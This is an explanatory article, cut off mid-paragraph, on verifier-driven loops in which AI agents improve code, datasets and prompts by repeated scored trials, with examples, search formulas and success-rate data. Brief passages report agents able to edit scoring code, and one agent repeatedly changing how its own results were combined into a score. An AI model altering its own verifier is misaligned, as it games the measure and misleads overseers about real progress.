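# Verifier-driven self-improvement loops: how agents improve code, data and prompts by iterative search

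## What the loop does and where it came from

A verifier-driven self-improvement loop improves a program, a dataset or a prompt by repeated trial. An AI agent makes a change and runs a test that returns a number. The agent keeps the change if the number got better, undoes it otherwise, and then tries another. "Agent" here means a language model plus the code, prompts, tools and memory that let it act on a computer; everything around the model is the *scaffold*, or harness. The agent edits the *artifact*, written x in formulas. The *verifier* is the procedure that runs the artifact and returns the number, called the *score*, s(x). The verifier is separate from the artifact, and the agent should not be able to change it.

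The example that made the method widely known is Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small code repository that came out in March 2026. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later ran AI at Tesla. His repository gives an agent one graphics processor (GPU) and a program that trains a small language model, and the agent spends the night trying to make the training work better. Three files matter:

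- `prepare.py` downloads the training text, sets the constants and contains the function that computes the score. Nobody edits it during a run.
- `train.py` contains the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights) and the training loop, about 630 lines in all. The agent may change anything in it.
- `program.md` contains the agent's instructions in ordinary English. The human edits this one.

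`train.py` is the artifact, and `prepare.py` supplies the verifier. In each round, the agent reads the current script and the record of earlier attempts, chooses an idea and edits the script. The edited version is the *candidate*. The agent runs it, which trains a new model from scratch for exactly five minutes, and reads the score. If the candidate scores better than the *incumbent*, the best version so far, it becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise, the agent restores the old file. The rule for deciding whether to keep a candidate is called the *acceptance rule*, and autoresearch's is about as simple as possible.

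*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reuses autoresearch. Its task instructions count a run as failed if it crashes, runs out of memory, exceeds its time limit or prints no readable score, though the agent may fix an obvious bug. They also forbid the agent from editing named parts of `prepare.py`, including the time budget, the amount of evaluation text and the scoring function, which the agent could otherwise change to improve its score without improving the model.

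The five-minute limit allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. It also makes very different changes comparable. A bigger model may get more out of each training step but completes fewer steps in five minutes, and the score shows which effect is larger. The drawback, as Karpathy notes, is that the winning script suits the machine it ran on, so people with different hardware cannot compare results. Whether a five-minute winner still wins in longer training has to be tested separately.

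The score is validation bits per byte, `val_bpb`, and lower is better. A language model reads text as tokens, which are chunks of a few characters, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Let p_i be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, on text outside its training data. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) defines the score as the sum of the losses −ln p_i, divided by the number of bytes B in the text, then divided by ln 2 to convert to bits.

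$$\text{val\_bpb} = \frac{-\sum_i \ln p_i}{B \ln 2}$$

A score of 1 means the model could in principle compress the text to one bit per byte, where the raw file uses eight. The loss is divided by bytes rather than tokens because a model with a larger vocabulary makes fewer, harder predictions about the same text, which alone would raise its loss per token.

### What a run looks like

Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces a chart of 83 experiments from the repository. The agent kept the changes from 15 of them and removed the rest from the script. The first improvement halved the batch (the amount of text the model processes before each weight update) from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000, so more updates fit into the five minutes. Later improvements lengthened the final stretch of training, in which the learning rate falls, added a layer, and shortened the span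 of text that some layers attend to.

A session log posted to the repository's discussion board starts at 0.9979 and ends at 0.9697, a drop of 2.8%. According to the blogger adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, the session took 10.5 hours on an H100, a data-center GPU, and halving the batch produced the biggest single gain. Some of the drop came from changes found in an earlier session. The agent had that session's log and applied its wins first, including the halved batch, before looking for new ones, which it found mostly in weight decay and in how the model's weights are initialized. One of the edits kept on the chart, a short warm-up of the learning rate, failed to reproduce, and Karpathy remarked that "these things are fragile."

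He also let an agent run for two days. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

For a run that one can follow row by row, the better source is Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*. Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, moved the autoresearch files over to a forecasting problem. The artifact is a script that combines 23 professional forecasts of euro-area growth into one. The verifier computes the root-mean-square error (RMSE, lower is better) of the combined forecast over 65 quarters ending in 2016. Shin asked the agent for a way to set the two tuning parameters of peLASSO, a statistical method that drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the rest toward equality. These are some of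 the 201 rows from the third of his three runs:

| Experiment | What the script did | RMSE | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took the simple average of all forecasters | 1.5043 | keep |
| 2 | Ran peLASSO, tuned by leaving out one past quarter at a time | 1.4692 | keep |
| 3 | Same, with one setting changed | none | crash |
| 4 | Tuned both parameters at once on a coarse grid | 1.9556 | discard |
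| 86 | Tuned on forecasts two steps ahead | 1.3539 | keep |
| 113 | Averaged over the best 2% of parameter values | 1.3202 | keep |
| 138 | Blended in 20% of a second method | 1.2533 | keep |
| 201 | Reweighted the blend's tuning criterion | 1.2159 | keep |

The agent kept 46 versions and discarded 152, and three crashed. It recorded each version before deciding whether to keep or revert it, so an interruption could not erase a failed attempt from the record.

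After the search ended, Shin ran a test that autoresearch does not include. He assembled data for 2017 to 2025, 36 quarters that had never been on the agent's machine, and scored each final script on them once. The scripts from the first two runs still beat the simple average, with errors 5% and 19% below it. The third run's script did 9% worse than the simple average it had started from.

The 65 quarters used to decide which scripts the agent kept are the *selection set*. The 36 later quarters are a *held-out set*, which no one used to choose or guide an edit. Shin wants a script that forecasts well in general. The artifact's *true quality*, f(x), is the score it would get if that could be measured with unlimited data, and its actual score is only an estimate. The best-scoring of 201 scripts is likely to have won partly by luck, so its score tends to overstate its true quality, which statisticians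 call the *winner's curse*. Even the two good results are weak evidence. With only 36 quarters, neither script beats the simple average at the usual thresholds of statistical significance (the one-sided p-values are 0.18 and 0.13), and Shin treats the tests as descriptive.

### The same cycle on a dataset, a scaffold and a prompt

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, ran the cycle on training data. Its staff gave an agent 11,000 hours of H100 time to find a better data mixture for a two-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions about images. They kept the model, training code, graders and compute fixed. The agent could choose sources and their proportions, filter samples, change their order and repeat scarce material. It could also import outside datasets or have another model write new annotations.

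An experiment took about 38 hours, roughly 450 times as long as in autoresearch. Keeping an agent session open that long would have been wasteful, so a small program checked the jobs every half hour and started a new session when a job finished. The new session continued the work from a logbook that earlier sessions had written. After 19 models had been trained, the mean score over ten benchmarks had risen from 58.8% to 62.8%. Five researchers had spent months on the starting mixture, so it was not a weak baseline.

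The scoring in this loop does not fully fit the definition of a verifier, because the agent controlled part of it. The staff fixed how each benchmark was graded but let the agent decide how to combine the results into one number, and the agent changed its formula several times. The best mixture was experiment 11 under the agent's final formula but experiment 5 under the staff's plain average.

*VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) lets one agent work on another agent's training data, training code and scaffold together. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra was improving an agent that fixes real software bugs, and the score was the number of bugs solved out of 150. While reading failed attempts, GPT-6-Astra noticed that the scaffold was using the wrong Python installation. Fixing that raised the score from 45 to 55. Later it expanded the training data from 1,536 examples to 4,096 and got 54. Autoresearch's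 rule would have discarded the larger dataset at this point, because 54 is lower than 55. GPT-6-Astra instead ran a second pass over the same data, which raised the score to 68. It settled on that version, which solved 53.7% of a separate set of test tasks.

In the same benchmark, another model, Kimi-K3, edited a prompt for a set of command-line tasks. It added a checklist telling the target agent to verify the requirements before declaring a task complete. The cycle is the same even though the artifact is now a few sentences of English, because the verifier still runs the tasks and counts how many succeed.

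### Editing an artifact and training a model

Training changes a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this thousands of times. The loop gets only one number from each experiment, with no indication of which change would improve it, so the agent has to guess what to try next. The advantage is that each edit is a few lines that a person can read and undo.

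In autoresearch, an inner loop trains a small model by gradient descent for five minutes, and an outer loop edits the training script. The script carries over to the next round, which trains a new model. The large language model that writes the edits stays the same throughout, so "self-improvement" is a loose name for most of these loops. Kahn points out that the agent in autoresearch is tuning a different, much smaller model.

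The distinction is easy to miss because both kinds of change affect the same score. In the bug-fixing run, changing the scaffold with the weights fixed raised the score from 45 to 55, while more training raised it from 54 to 68. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that if a system does better after someone revises its harness, that does not show that the model has learned anything.

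### Ancestry, and the AutoML objection

The idea of improving programs by keeping the ones that score well is decades old. Genetic programming, which John Koza popularized around 1990, keeps a population of small programs and makes new ones by randomly altering and recombining those that score better. Its weakness is that most random changes to a program break it.

In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch replaced the random changes with a language model that takes high-scoring versions of a function and writes a new one. This changed the *proposal distribution* (K), the probability of generating each possible candidate given the starting version and the history. A language model is far more likely than random changes to produce code that runs. FunSearch found new constructions in combinatorics, and in 2025 AlphaEvolve extended the method from single functions to whole programs.

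AIDE, also from 2025, applied the idea to machine-learning engineering. It stores its scripts in a tree and asks a model to draft a new one, debug a broken one or improve a working one. Drafting, debugging and improving are *operators*, the procedures that produce candidates. The rule for choosing which stored version to build on is the *search policy*. Autoresearch's policy is to always build on the incumbent. Prompt optimizers such as GEPA (2025) run the cycle on instructions. A model reads transcripts of attempts, writes down what went wrong and revises the prompt. Iterating in any of these ways is worthwhile only if it beats *best-of-N*, which draws N candidates independently and keeps the highest scorer.

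When autoresearch appeared, some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated tuning of models that Google, Microsoft and others had practiced for years. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that the older search over model designs was "totally useless by comparison", because here a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. The disagreement is about the *search space*, the set of artifacts a loop can produce. AutoML typically searches settings that someone listed in advance, while autoresearch can produce anything that fits in `train.py`.

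Karpathy's own chart gives the critics some support. The first eleven improvements on it are all changes to settings (batch size, learning rates, depth, window lengths) that a person could have listed beforehand. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) shows edits that an agent kept in similar runs. One changes an optimizer constant from 0.95 to 0.97, which is ordinary tuning. Another replaces the model's normalization layers with a different type, which takes new code, although a designer could have included that choice in a predefined list of options too.

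Other edits would be harder to list in advance. In Karpathy's longer run, according to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the agent noticed that the attention mechanism was missing a multiplier, which left attention too diffuse. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, describe an agent that found some layers running through a slow code path and moved them to a fast one. Later proposals used the time saved to train on more text. The researchers counted 157 architecture proposals among 1,197 trials, about 13%, though that figure includes failures, and the agents kept only 45 edits of any kind. They report that the agents combined known techniques and came up with nothing as new as the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

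The clearest case for free code edits comes from Shin's second run. Shin told the agent to stick to tuning peLASSO and not to combine it with other methods, but also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. The agent eventually ranked the forecasters by recent accuracy, took the median of the best ones and corrected the result for its latest error. This script beat the simple average by 19% on the held-out quarters. Without the error correction the advantage shrinks to 1%, so nearly all of it depended on a step that tuning peLASSO's settings could not have produced.

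## The loop written as a search algorithm

Autoresearch, Shin's forecasting runs and the Hugging Face data search have the same parts. If we give each part a symbol, we can calculate properties of a loop, such as the expected wait until its next improvement or which artifacts it can never reach.

The loop searches a space 𝒳 of artifacts. Each artifact x has a true quality f(x), and each run of the verifier returns a score s(x) = f(x) + ε, where the error ε can differ between runs. Higher values are better in the formulas below, so a loss such as `val_bpb` enters with its sign flipped.

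The proposal distribution K(y | x, h) is the probability that the agent writes candidate y when it starts from version x and has seen the history h of earlier edits, scores and logs. Nobody can write K down for a language model, but running the model draws a sample from it. Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, simplifies the mathematics by making K depend only on the current version, but most real agents also read some of the history.

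Besides the search policy and the acceptance rule, a loop needs a stopping rule, which ends the run when the time is up, when progress stalls or when a score reaches a target. The whole loop then takes ten lines:

```
1   store ← {x0 with its score};  h ← empty
2   repeat
3       x ← SearchPolicy(store)              # which version to build on
4       o ← ChooseOperator(x, h)             # draft, improve, debug, combine
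5       y ← sample from K_o( · | x, h)       # the model writes a candidate
6       s(y) ← Verifier(y)                   # run it and read the score
7       store ← AcceptanceRule(store, y, s(y))
8       h ← h + (x, y, s(y), log)
9   until StoppingRule(h)
10  return the version in store with the best score
```

In autoresearch the store holds only the incumbent, so line 3 has no choice to make.

### Policies and operators

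*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) divides this loop into a search policy (line 3) and a set of operators (lines 4 and 5). Its main example is AIDE, an agent for machine-learning engineering. AIDE first drafts a fixed number of scripts from scratch. It then asks the model either to make exactly one measurable change to the highest-scoring script or to repair a script that crashed. Its search policy is plain hill climbing because it always improves the best script in its tree.

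AIDE's score comes from five-fold cross-validation. The script trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, five times in all, with a different fifth held back each time. The agent writes this scoring code itself, so AIDE has no verifier in the strict sense of a procedure that is separate from what the agent edits.

Other search methods fill in the same lines differently. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) describes one called sequential conditioned sampling, which selects by score only at the end. It generates a batch of programs, shows the model three random ones that ran without crashing, and asks for the next batch.

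| Method | What the store holds | What the model starts from | What happens to a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | The best so far | The task description only | Stays if it scores highest |
| Hill climbing | The incumbent | The incumbent | Replaces the incumbent if it scores higher |
| Tree search | Every version | A version with a high score or few visits | Always stays |
| Evolution | A population of fixed size | One or two versions, drawn in proportion to score | Replaces the lowest scorer |
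| Sequential conditioned sampling | The latest batch | Three random programs that ran | Stays for the next batch if it runs |

The tree-search entry needs a formula. Monte Carlo tree search, the version that Toledo and colleagues use, walks down the tree from the root and at each fork takes the child v of the current node u with the largest value of

$$Q(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here Q is the average score found below a node, N counts visits to it, and c sets how much the search favors less-visited branches. Suppose the search has visited a node 20 times. One child has an average of 0.80 from 16 visits and another has 0.75 from 4. With c = 0, the search picks the first child. With c = 0.25, the values are 0.91 and 0.97, so it picks the second, which has a lower average but fewer visits.

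Splitting the loop this way lets researchers change one half and hold the other fixed. Toledo and colleagues kept hill climbing as the search method and rewrote AIDE's operators, and the share of attempts that won a medal in 22 Kaggle data-science competitions rose from 39.8% to 45.5%. When they varied c and kept AIDE's original operators, the results changed little.

Best-of-N is a special case of the loop. If K does not depend on x, every candidate is a fresh draw, and keeping the better score each time returns the highest scorer. Iteration can beat best-of-N only if changing a good version tends to produce another good one. Li tested this on programs that pack items into bins. Iterating beat best-of-N at the same number of evaluations when the instruction was simply to write an improved or alternative version. When the instruction was to rewrite the program, the quality of the new program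 barely depended on the old one, and best-of-N scored higher. The margins were small in both cases, at most 0.0035 on a scale where the starting program scored 0.943.

### How long a loop waits for an improvement

Let p be the probability that one proposal improves on the incumbent. It is the total probability that K gives to better artifacts:

$$p(x) = \sum_{y:\, f(y) > f(x)} K(y \mid x, h)$$

If the tries are independent and p does not change, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the first success takes 1/p tries on average.

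| Proposals that improve the artifact | Average wait | Chance of success in 10 tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 65% | 29 |
| 1 in 35 | 35 | 25% | 104 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 9.6% | 299 |

The middle row is the rate in Karpathy's two-day run, where the agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments. At five minutes an experiment, even the 299 tries in the bottom row take only about a day. A low p is impractical when the verifier is slow. A Hugging Face experiment took 38 hours, so ten of them in sequence would take 16 days.

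The formula also assumes that the tries are independent. Li asked Claude Haiku 5.5 for 600 separate small edits to the same bin-packing program, and 599 of the resulting programs had identical quality. For a proposer like that, p is close to either 0 or 1, and ten tries are only slightly more likely to succeed than one.

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, turn the same arithmetic into a theorem about a loop with a finish line. A language model has to produce a program together with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. The work passes through four stages. The model writes the code, gets it to compile, finds the loop invariants (facts that stay true each time a loop repeats, which the proof needs) and gets an automatic solver to complete the proof. Each attempt passes the current stage with probability δ. A failed attempt means trying the same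 stage again, and a stage once passed stays passed. Each stage then takes 1/δ attempts on average, so for the total number of attempts τ,

$$E[\tau] = 4 \times \frac{1}{\delta} = \frac{4}{\delta}$$

With δ = 0.5 the loop needs 8 attempts on average, and with δ = 0.3 it needs 13.3. For any δ above zero it finishes eventually with probability 1.

All of this depends on δ being the same at every stage and unaffected by earlier failures. The 90,000 trials that accompany the theorem don't test that assumption, because they are random draws from the same mathematical model and involve no language model. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that δ may drift in practice as the language model's context fills up.

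Variation in δ between tasks matters even if δ is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks have δ = 0.9 and half have δ = 0.1. The average number of attempts is (4.4 + 40)/2, or about 22, whereas a calculation from the average δ of 0.5 would give 8. If the model cannot find the invariant for some task, δ is zero for that task and the loop never ends.

Separately, the theorem's bound on long runs is too tight even under its own assumptions, because it leaves out the many ways failures can be spread over four stages. For δ = 0.5, the bound gives a chance of about 0.01% of needing more than 16 attempts. The exact figure is 1.1%, which fits the paper's simulations, where the 99th percentile was 17 attempts. An engineer who used the bound to set a timeout would cut off far more runs than expected.

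In an open-ended loop, p usually falls as the incumbent gets better, because the easy improvements tend to be found first. If four successive improvements have probabilities of 1 in 5, 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 40 per round, the expected total wait is 75 rounds, 40 of them for the last improvement.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each across four evolutionary systems and traced each winning program back to its starting point. The median winner was only 4 edits from the start on programming-contest problems and 6 on mathematical ones. Most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner.

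The right search policy depends partly on how p varies across the stored versions. Improvements are *dense* when almost any decent version can be improved again within a few tries. The loop should then stay with the incumbent, since every round spent elsewhere gives up a likely gain. Improvements are *sparse* when most versions, possibly including the incumbent, have hardly any. In that case, a lower-scoring version may be a better starting point because its p is higher.

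*FML-bench* (2026) compares six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks and finds a pattern of this kind. Greedy search tended to do better where opportunities were dense, and tree search and evolution where they were sparse. An agent that broadened its search whenever progress stalled beat all six. The paper treats this as initial support for the explanation, and that caution seems right because the researchers built the agent after seeing the pattern.

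### Gains that need two edits

Sometimes p is exactly zero even though a better artifact is close by. Suppose a training script scores 70. Raising the learning rate makes training unstable and lowers the score to 68. Adding a warm-up period at the old learning rate wastes a few steps and lowers the score to 69. Making both changes makes training fast and stable and raises the score to 75.

A strict hill climber that makes one edit at a time never reaches 75. The higher learning rate alone gives 68 and the warm-up alone gives 69, so it reverts each one. Every attempt starts again from 70, so more rounds don't help. The waiting-time formula gives the same answer, since with p = 0 the chance of success is zero for every n.

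The bug-fixing run in VibeTraining-Bench may be a real example of two edits that help only together. The larger training set helped only after a second pass over it. If a second pass over the original data would not have helped, neither edit was worth keeping by itself.

One solution is to make both edits in the same proposal. If the model picks each edit independently with probability 1 in 20, it picks both once every 400 rounds on average. A gain that needs three such edits would take 8,000 rounds on average.

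A loop that can keep the half-finished version does far better. At best, it takes about 10 rounds to find either edit and another 20 to find the missing one, 30 in all. In practice it takes longer, because the loop can't distinguish a useful bad edit from a useless one and so has to keep many bad versions and use rounds on them.

The methods in the table differ in how they cross such a gap. Tree search keeps the version that scored 68 and may return to it. Evolution can combine the versions that scored 68 and 69 in one step, if both stay in the population long enough. When scores are noisy, a worse version may also be accepted by chance.

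Another advantage of a language model is that its edits are not independent. A model trained on text about training neural networks has learned that warm-up and high learning rates go together, so it may propose the pair far more often than 1 time in 400. The operator's wording can remove this advantage. AIDE's instruction to make exactly one measurable change makes it easy to see what changed the score, but it also rules out the double edit. AIDE can then reach 75 only if one of its opening drafts already contains both changes.

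### The formulation sets the ceiling

A loop cannot return anything better than the best artifact in its search space, and a person usually chooses that space. Gideoni and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for a problem called the uncertainty inequality.

The problem concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the same function as a mix of frequencies. For a certain class of functions, each of the two has a distance from zero beyond which it never goes negative, and the product of these distances cannot fall below some constant. Nobody knows the constant exactly, but the product for any function in the class is an upper bound on it, so the aim is to find a function with a small product.

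In 2017 mathematicians built such a function from Hermite polynomials with three free coefficients and got 0.3523. AlphaEvolve searched over the same three coefficients and got 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then ran best-of-N, sequential conditioned sampling and ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, with a budget of $20 each. All three also got 0.3521.

Next they changed the formulation. They allowed higher-order polynomials, which gave the search four more coefficients and so a larger class of functions. They also rescaled the polynomials, because the original scaling caused numerical errors at high orders. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. Changing the formulation improved the result roughly twenty times as much as searching within the old one had.

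*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve's users also tried another formulation of this problem, in which the system chose where the polynomial touches zero instead of choosing its coefficients. People decided what the system would search over in this formulation too.

Gideoni and colleagues also tested the effect of shrinking the search space. One problem is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, and good solutions reach about 2.64. When they banned circles with a radius above 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514.

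The search method may still matter. Identical results suggest that every method has reached the ceiling, and on other problems the methods were far below it. One such problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in eleven dimensions. AlphaEvolve found 593, while the two simple methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert hints, so this doesn't show that its algorithm is better, but it does show that $20 of search can end far below what the formulation allows.

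K can impose a lower ceiling, since the model may practically never write some of the artifacts that are allowed. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran chains in which a language model altered a small program 300 times in a row. The programs steered an agent around a grid, and every valid result was accepted, whatever its quality. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the alterations returned to a program structure that had already appeared, usually with a detail such as "left" swapped for "right". The random mutations of classical genetic programming returned to earlier structures far less.

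The setting is artificial, with a tiny programming language and a small model. The model also received only the current program as input, so it could not detect that it was repeating itself.

### Where the model strains

Real agents usually see what they tried before, so their proposals are not independent draws. This is the first place where the simple arithmetic may fail. Ideally, ten proposals from such an agent are better than ten independent draws, because the agent can rule out what didn't work.

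The evidence that agents benefit from a record of their earlier attempts is mixed. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added during their runs were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. When Toledo and colleagues switched off AIDE's memory, a running summary of all earlier attempts, the agent's medal rate hardly changed. For agents like these, it may be a fair approximation to treat each proposal as depending only on the current version.

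K also changes during a run, sometimes by design. In Toledo and colleagues' operators, the prompt specifies a minimal change when a version has fewer than two offspring, then moderate and later advanced changes as that number grows. In such a loop, the success rate over the first ten rounds is weak evidence of the success rate at round 100.

The algorithm also simplifies the verifier's output to one number. A number can show that a script crashed but not why, whereas the error message often points to the faulty line. Gideoni and colleagues could leave such messages out for the mathematical problems. In the Kaggle competitions, the first version of a script almost never ran, so they had to add a step to both simple methods in which the model reads the error and repairs the code until it works.

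The last difficulty is that K is not reversible. K would be reversible if a model that edited programs repeatedly, with no selection, went from x to y as often as from y to x in the long run. This is different from undoing an edit, which any loop can do by restoring the old file. There is no reason to expect a language model's edits to be reversible in this sense. For example, a model may readily add a safety check to a program but almost never propose deleting one.

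If K is reversible and the noise in the scores meets some further conditions, one can use standard mathematics to predict the average quality at which a loop will settle, by observing the edits the model makes without selection. Li made such predictions for bin packing before running the searches. Loops that edited the existing program achieved 62–88% of the predicted gain, and loops that wrote new programs achieved 109–119%.

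## Choosing what to try next

In the search algorithm, each proposal is one draw from K. The model writes that proposal after reading a prompt, so K depends on the prompt and on what the model learned in training.

The prompt usually contains the task text (`program.md` in autoresearch), the current artifact and some record of past results. The model also draws on what it learned in training.

Loops differ most in how much of the record they show the model. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), models rewrite their own instructions. Each model receives the current instruction, a task description and four examples it got wrong, and writes four new versions. The loop in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the model far more. It improves the scaffold of a coding agent whose transcripts run to millions of tokens. One agent reads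 the transcripts and reports why each task failed or succeeded. A second agent starts from an overview of those reports, can open the originals to check something, and then edits the scaffold.

Every proposal contains an edit, and many also contain a reason for it. Lin and colleagues require the editing agent to record the failure it saw, the cause it suspects and the fix it chose, and to list the tasks it expects to fix and those it might break. Autoresearch uses only the score to decide whether to accept an edit.

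### The hypothesis and the edit

The hypothesis is the claim about why a change should help. In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), the psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar describe science as a search through a hypothesis space of possible explanations and an experiment space of possible tests. Klahr's *Children, Adults, and Machines as Discovery Systems* (1994) adds a step that connects the two, in which the scientist compares a hypothesis's prediction with the experiment's result.

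The evidence for this account comes from an experiment with a toy robot tank called BigTrak. In *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, Dunbar and Klahr (1988) taught 20 undergraduates to program the tank with keys for moving, turning and firing. They then pointed to a key marked RPT, which takes a number N, and asked the students to find out what it did. The key repeats the last N instructions once, but 17 students began by assuming that N was the number of repetitions. The students wrote about 18 programs each, and 19 of the 20 eventually found the rule.

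Seven students, whom Dunbar and Klahr call Theorists, found the rule by rejecting their first idea of what N did and thinking of a better one. The other thirteen, the Experimenters, stopped stating hypotheses and varied N and the program's length until one result revealed the rule. Overall, the students ran 28% of their experiments without stating a hypothesis. So an experiment can be useful without a correct hypothesis, or any hypothesis. In a second study, however, five of ten students listed the correct rule among their guesses before running any programs.

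Some experiments also rule out more hypotheses than others. A one-instruction program followed by RPT 1 makes the tank behave in a way that fits seven of the eight hypotheses the students commonly held. A program of three different instructions followed by RPT 2 produces behavior that fits only the correct one.

In an artifact loop, the edited artifact is the experiment and the score is its result. The ten-line algorithm doesn't record the hypothesis behind an edit, so an edit can work even if the reason for trying it was wrong, and no one may notice. For example, halving the batch size improved autoresearch's score. The gain may have come from the extra updates, or from the noisier updates that smaller batches produce, which may lead training to better weights. The score can't distinguish these explanations because either effect would improve it.

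Training both versions for the same number of updates, regardless of how long each takes, could separate the effect of the smaller batch from that of the extra updates. If the extra updates were the cause, the smaller batch should lose its advantage. Autoresearch would never run this test, because it breaks the five-minute rule and can't produce a new incumbent.

People often skip such tests too. Dunbar and Klahr cite earlier studies in which children, and sometimes adults, tried to make an effect happen when their task was to find its cause. Schauble, Klopfer and Raghavan (1991), in *Students' transition from an engineering model to a science model of experimentation*, call this the engineering model of experimentation. It mostly suits an artifact loop, since the goal is a better artifact. A wrong explanation of why an edit worked does no harm in that round, but it may do harm later, when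 the agent uses it to choose the next edit or when someone moves the script to a machine where the real cause no longer applies.

*A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* adds a space of ways to represent data and a space of experimental procedures. The person who writes the verifier largely chooses the representation and the procedure before an artifact loop starts.

### How often a proposal helps

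Hu and Tang measured proposals more carefully than most by scoring every candidate on 600 held-out questions, including those the loop rejected. In most runs, the same model was both the proposer, which writes the instructions, and the solver, which follows them.

The solver had three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run started from a one-sentence instruction. The table gives the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent and the average change in held-out accuracy that the later rewrites caused. The proposers are Alibaba's Qwen models, and the numbers in their names are parameter counts in billions.

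| Proposer | Solver | Task | First rewrites that helped | Later rewrites that helped | Average effect of later rewrites (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | same | TREC | 100% | 8% | −13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | same | Banking77 | 0% | 4% | −10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | same | GSM8K | 0% | 39% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | same | TREC | 100% | 15% | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | same | Banking77 | 25% | 38% | −0.2 |
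| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TREC | 75% | 9% | −11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Banking77 | 25% | 20% | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 50% | 20% | −4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | same | TREC | 100% | 7% | −9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | same | Banking77 | 100% | 20% | −1.0 |

After the first round, between 4% and 39% of rewrites helped, and the average rewrite did harm in every setting. The shares near 40% may overstate how many rewrites really helped. On Banking77, the 7B model's later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on average, with little variation between them, while the measurement error is 1.5 to 2 points. If most rewrites had no effect, chance alone would make many of them look like small improvements.

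The first-round shares are rough. For Qwen3.5-4B, each rests on only four rewrites.

If 8% of rewrites help and each round produces four, a round has a 28% chance (1 − 0.92⁴) of containing at least one improvement. The real chance is probably lower, because rewrites from the same round resemble one another.

A bare one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, so Hu and Tang also restarted Qwen3.5-4B from a good instruction from an earlier run. On TREC, only 5% of its rewrites helped, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 14 points. On Banking77, 45% helped, but only 5% by more than 2 points.

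A stronger proposer did not consistently raise the share of later rewrites that helped. When the 14B model wrote instructions for the 1.5B solver, that share went from 8% to 9% on TREC, rose on Banking77 and fell on GSM8K. But the final gains on TREC were 26 to 33 points, compared with 14 to 24 when the small model wrote its own instructions. The first accepted rewrite produced 70–78% of the 14B model's gain. A loop throws away most of its bad proposals, so one very good proposal can matter more than the average quality of proposals. The 14B model brought no comparable benefit on Banking77 or GSM8K.

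These rates come from small models editing short instructions and may be quite different for large models editing code. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) counted outcomes in the public logs of AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code behind published machine-learning papers. In the first two iterations, 70% of the changes helped. From the sixth iteration on, 43% did, and the average gain from a helpful change had fallen from 3.6% to 0.3%. In Karpathy's two-day run, only 3% of experiments produced an improvement. AutoSOTA's rate depends partly on how Ji and Ding define a helpful change. They count any change that beat the accepted baseline, however slightly, and a gain of 0.3% could sometimes be luck.

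### What a hint is worth

A person can improve K directly by putting expert knowledge in the task text. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with ShinkaEvolve on packing 26 circles into a square. They ran it three times with its default prompt and three times with a prompt that contained very little domain knowledge, keeping the model, settings and starting program the same.

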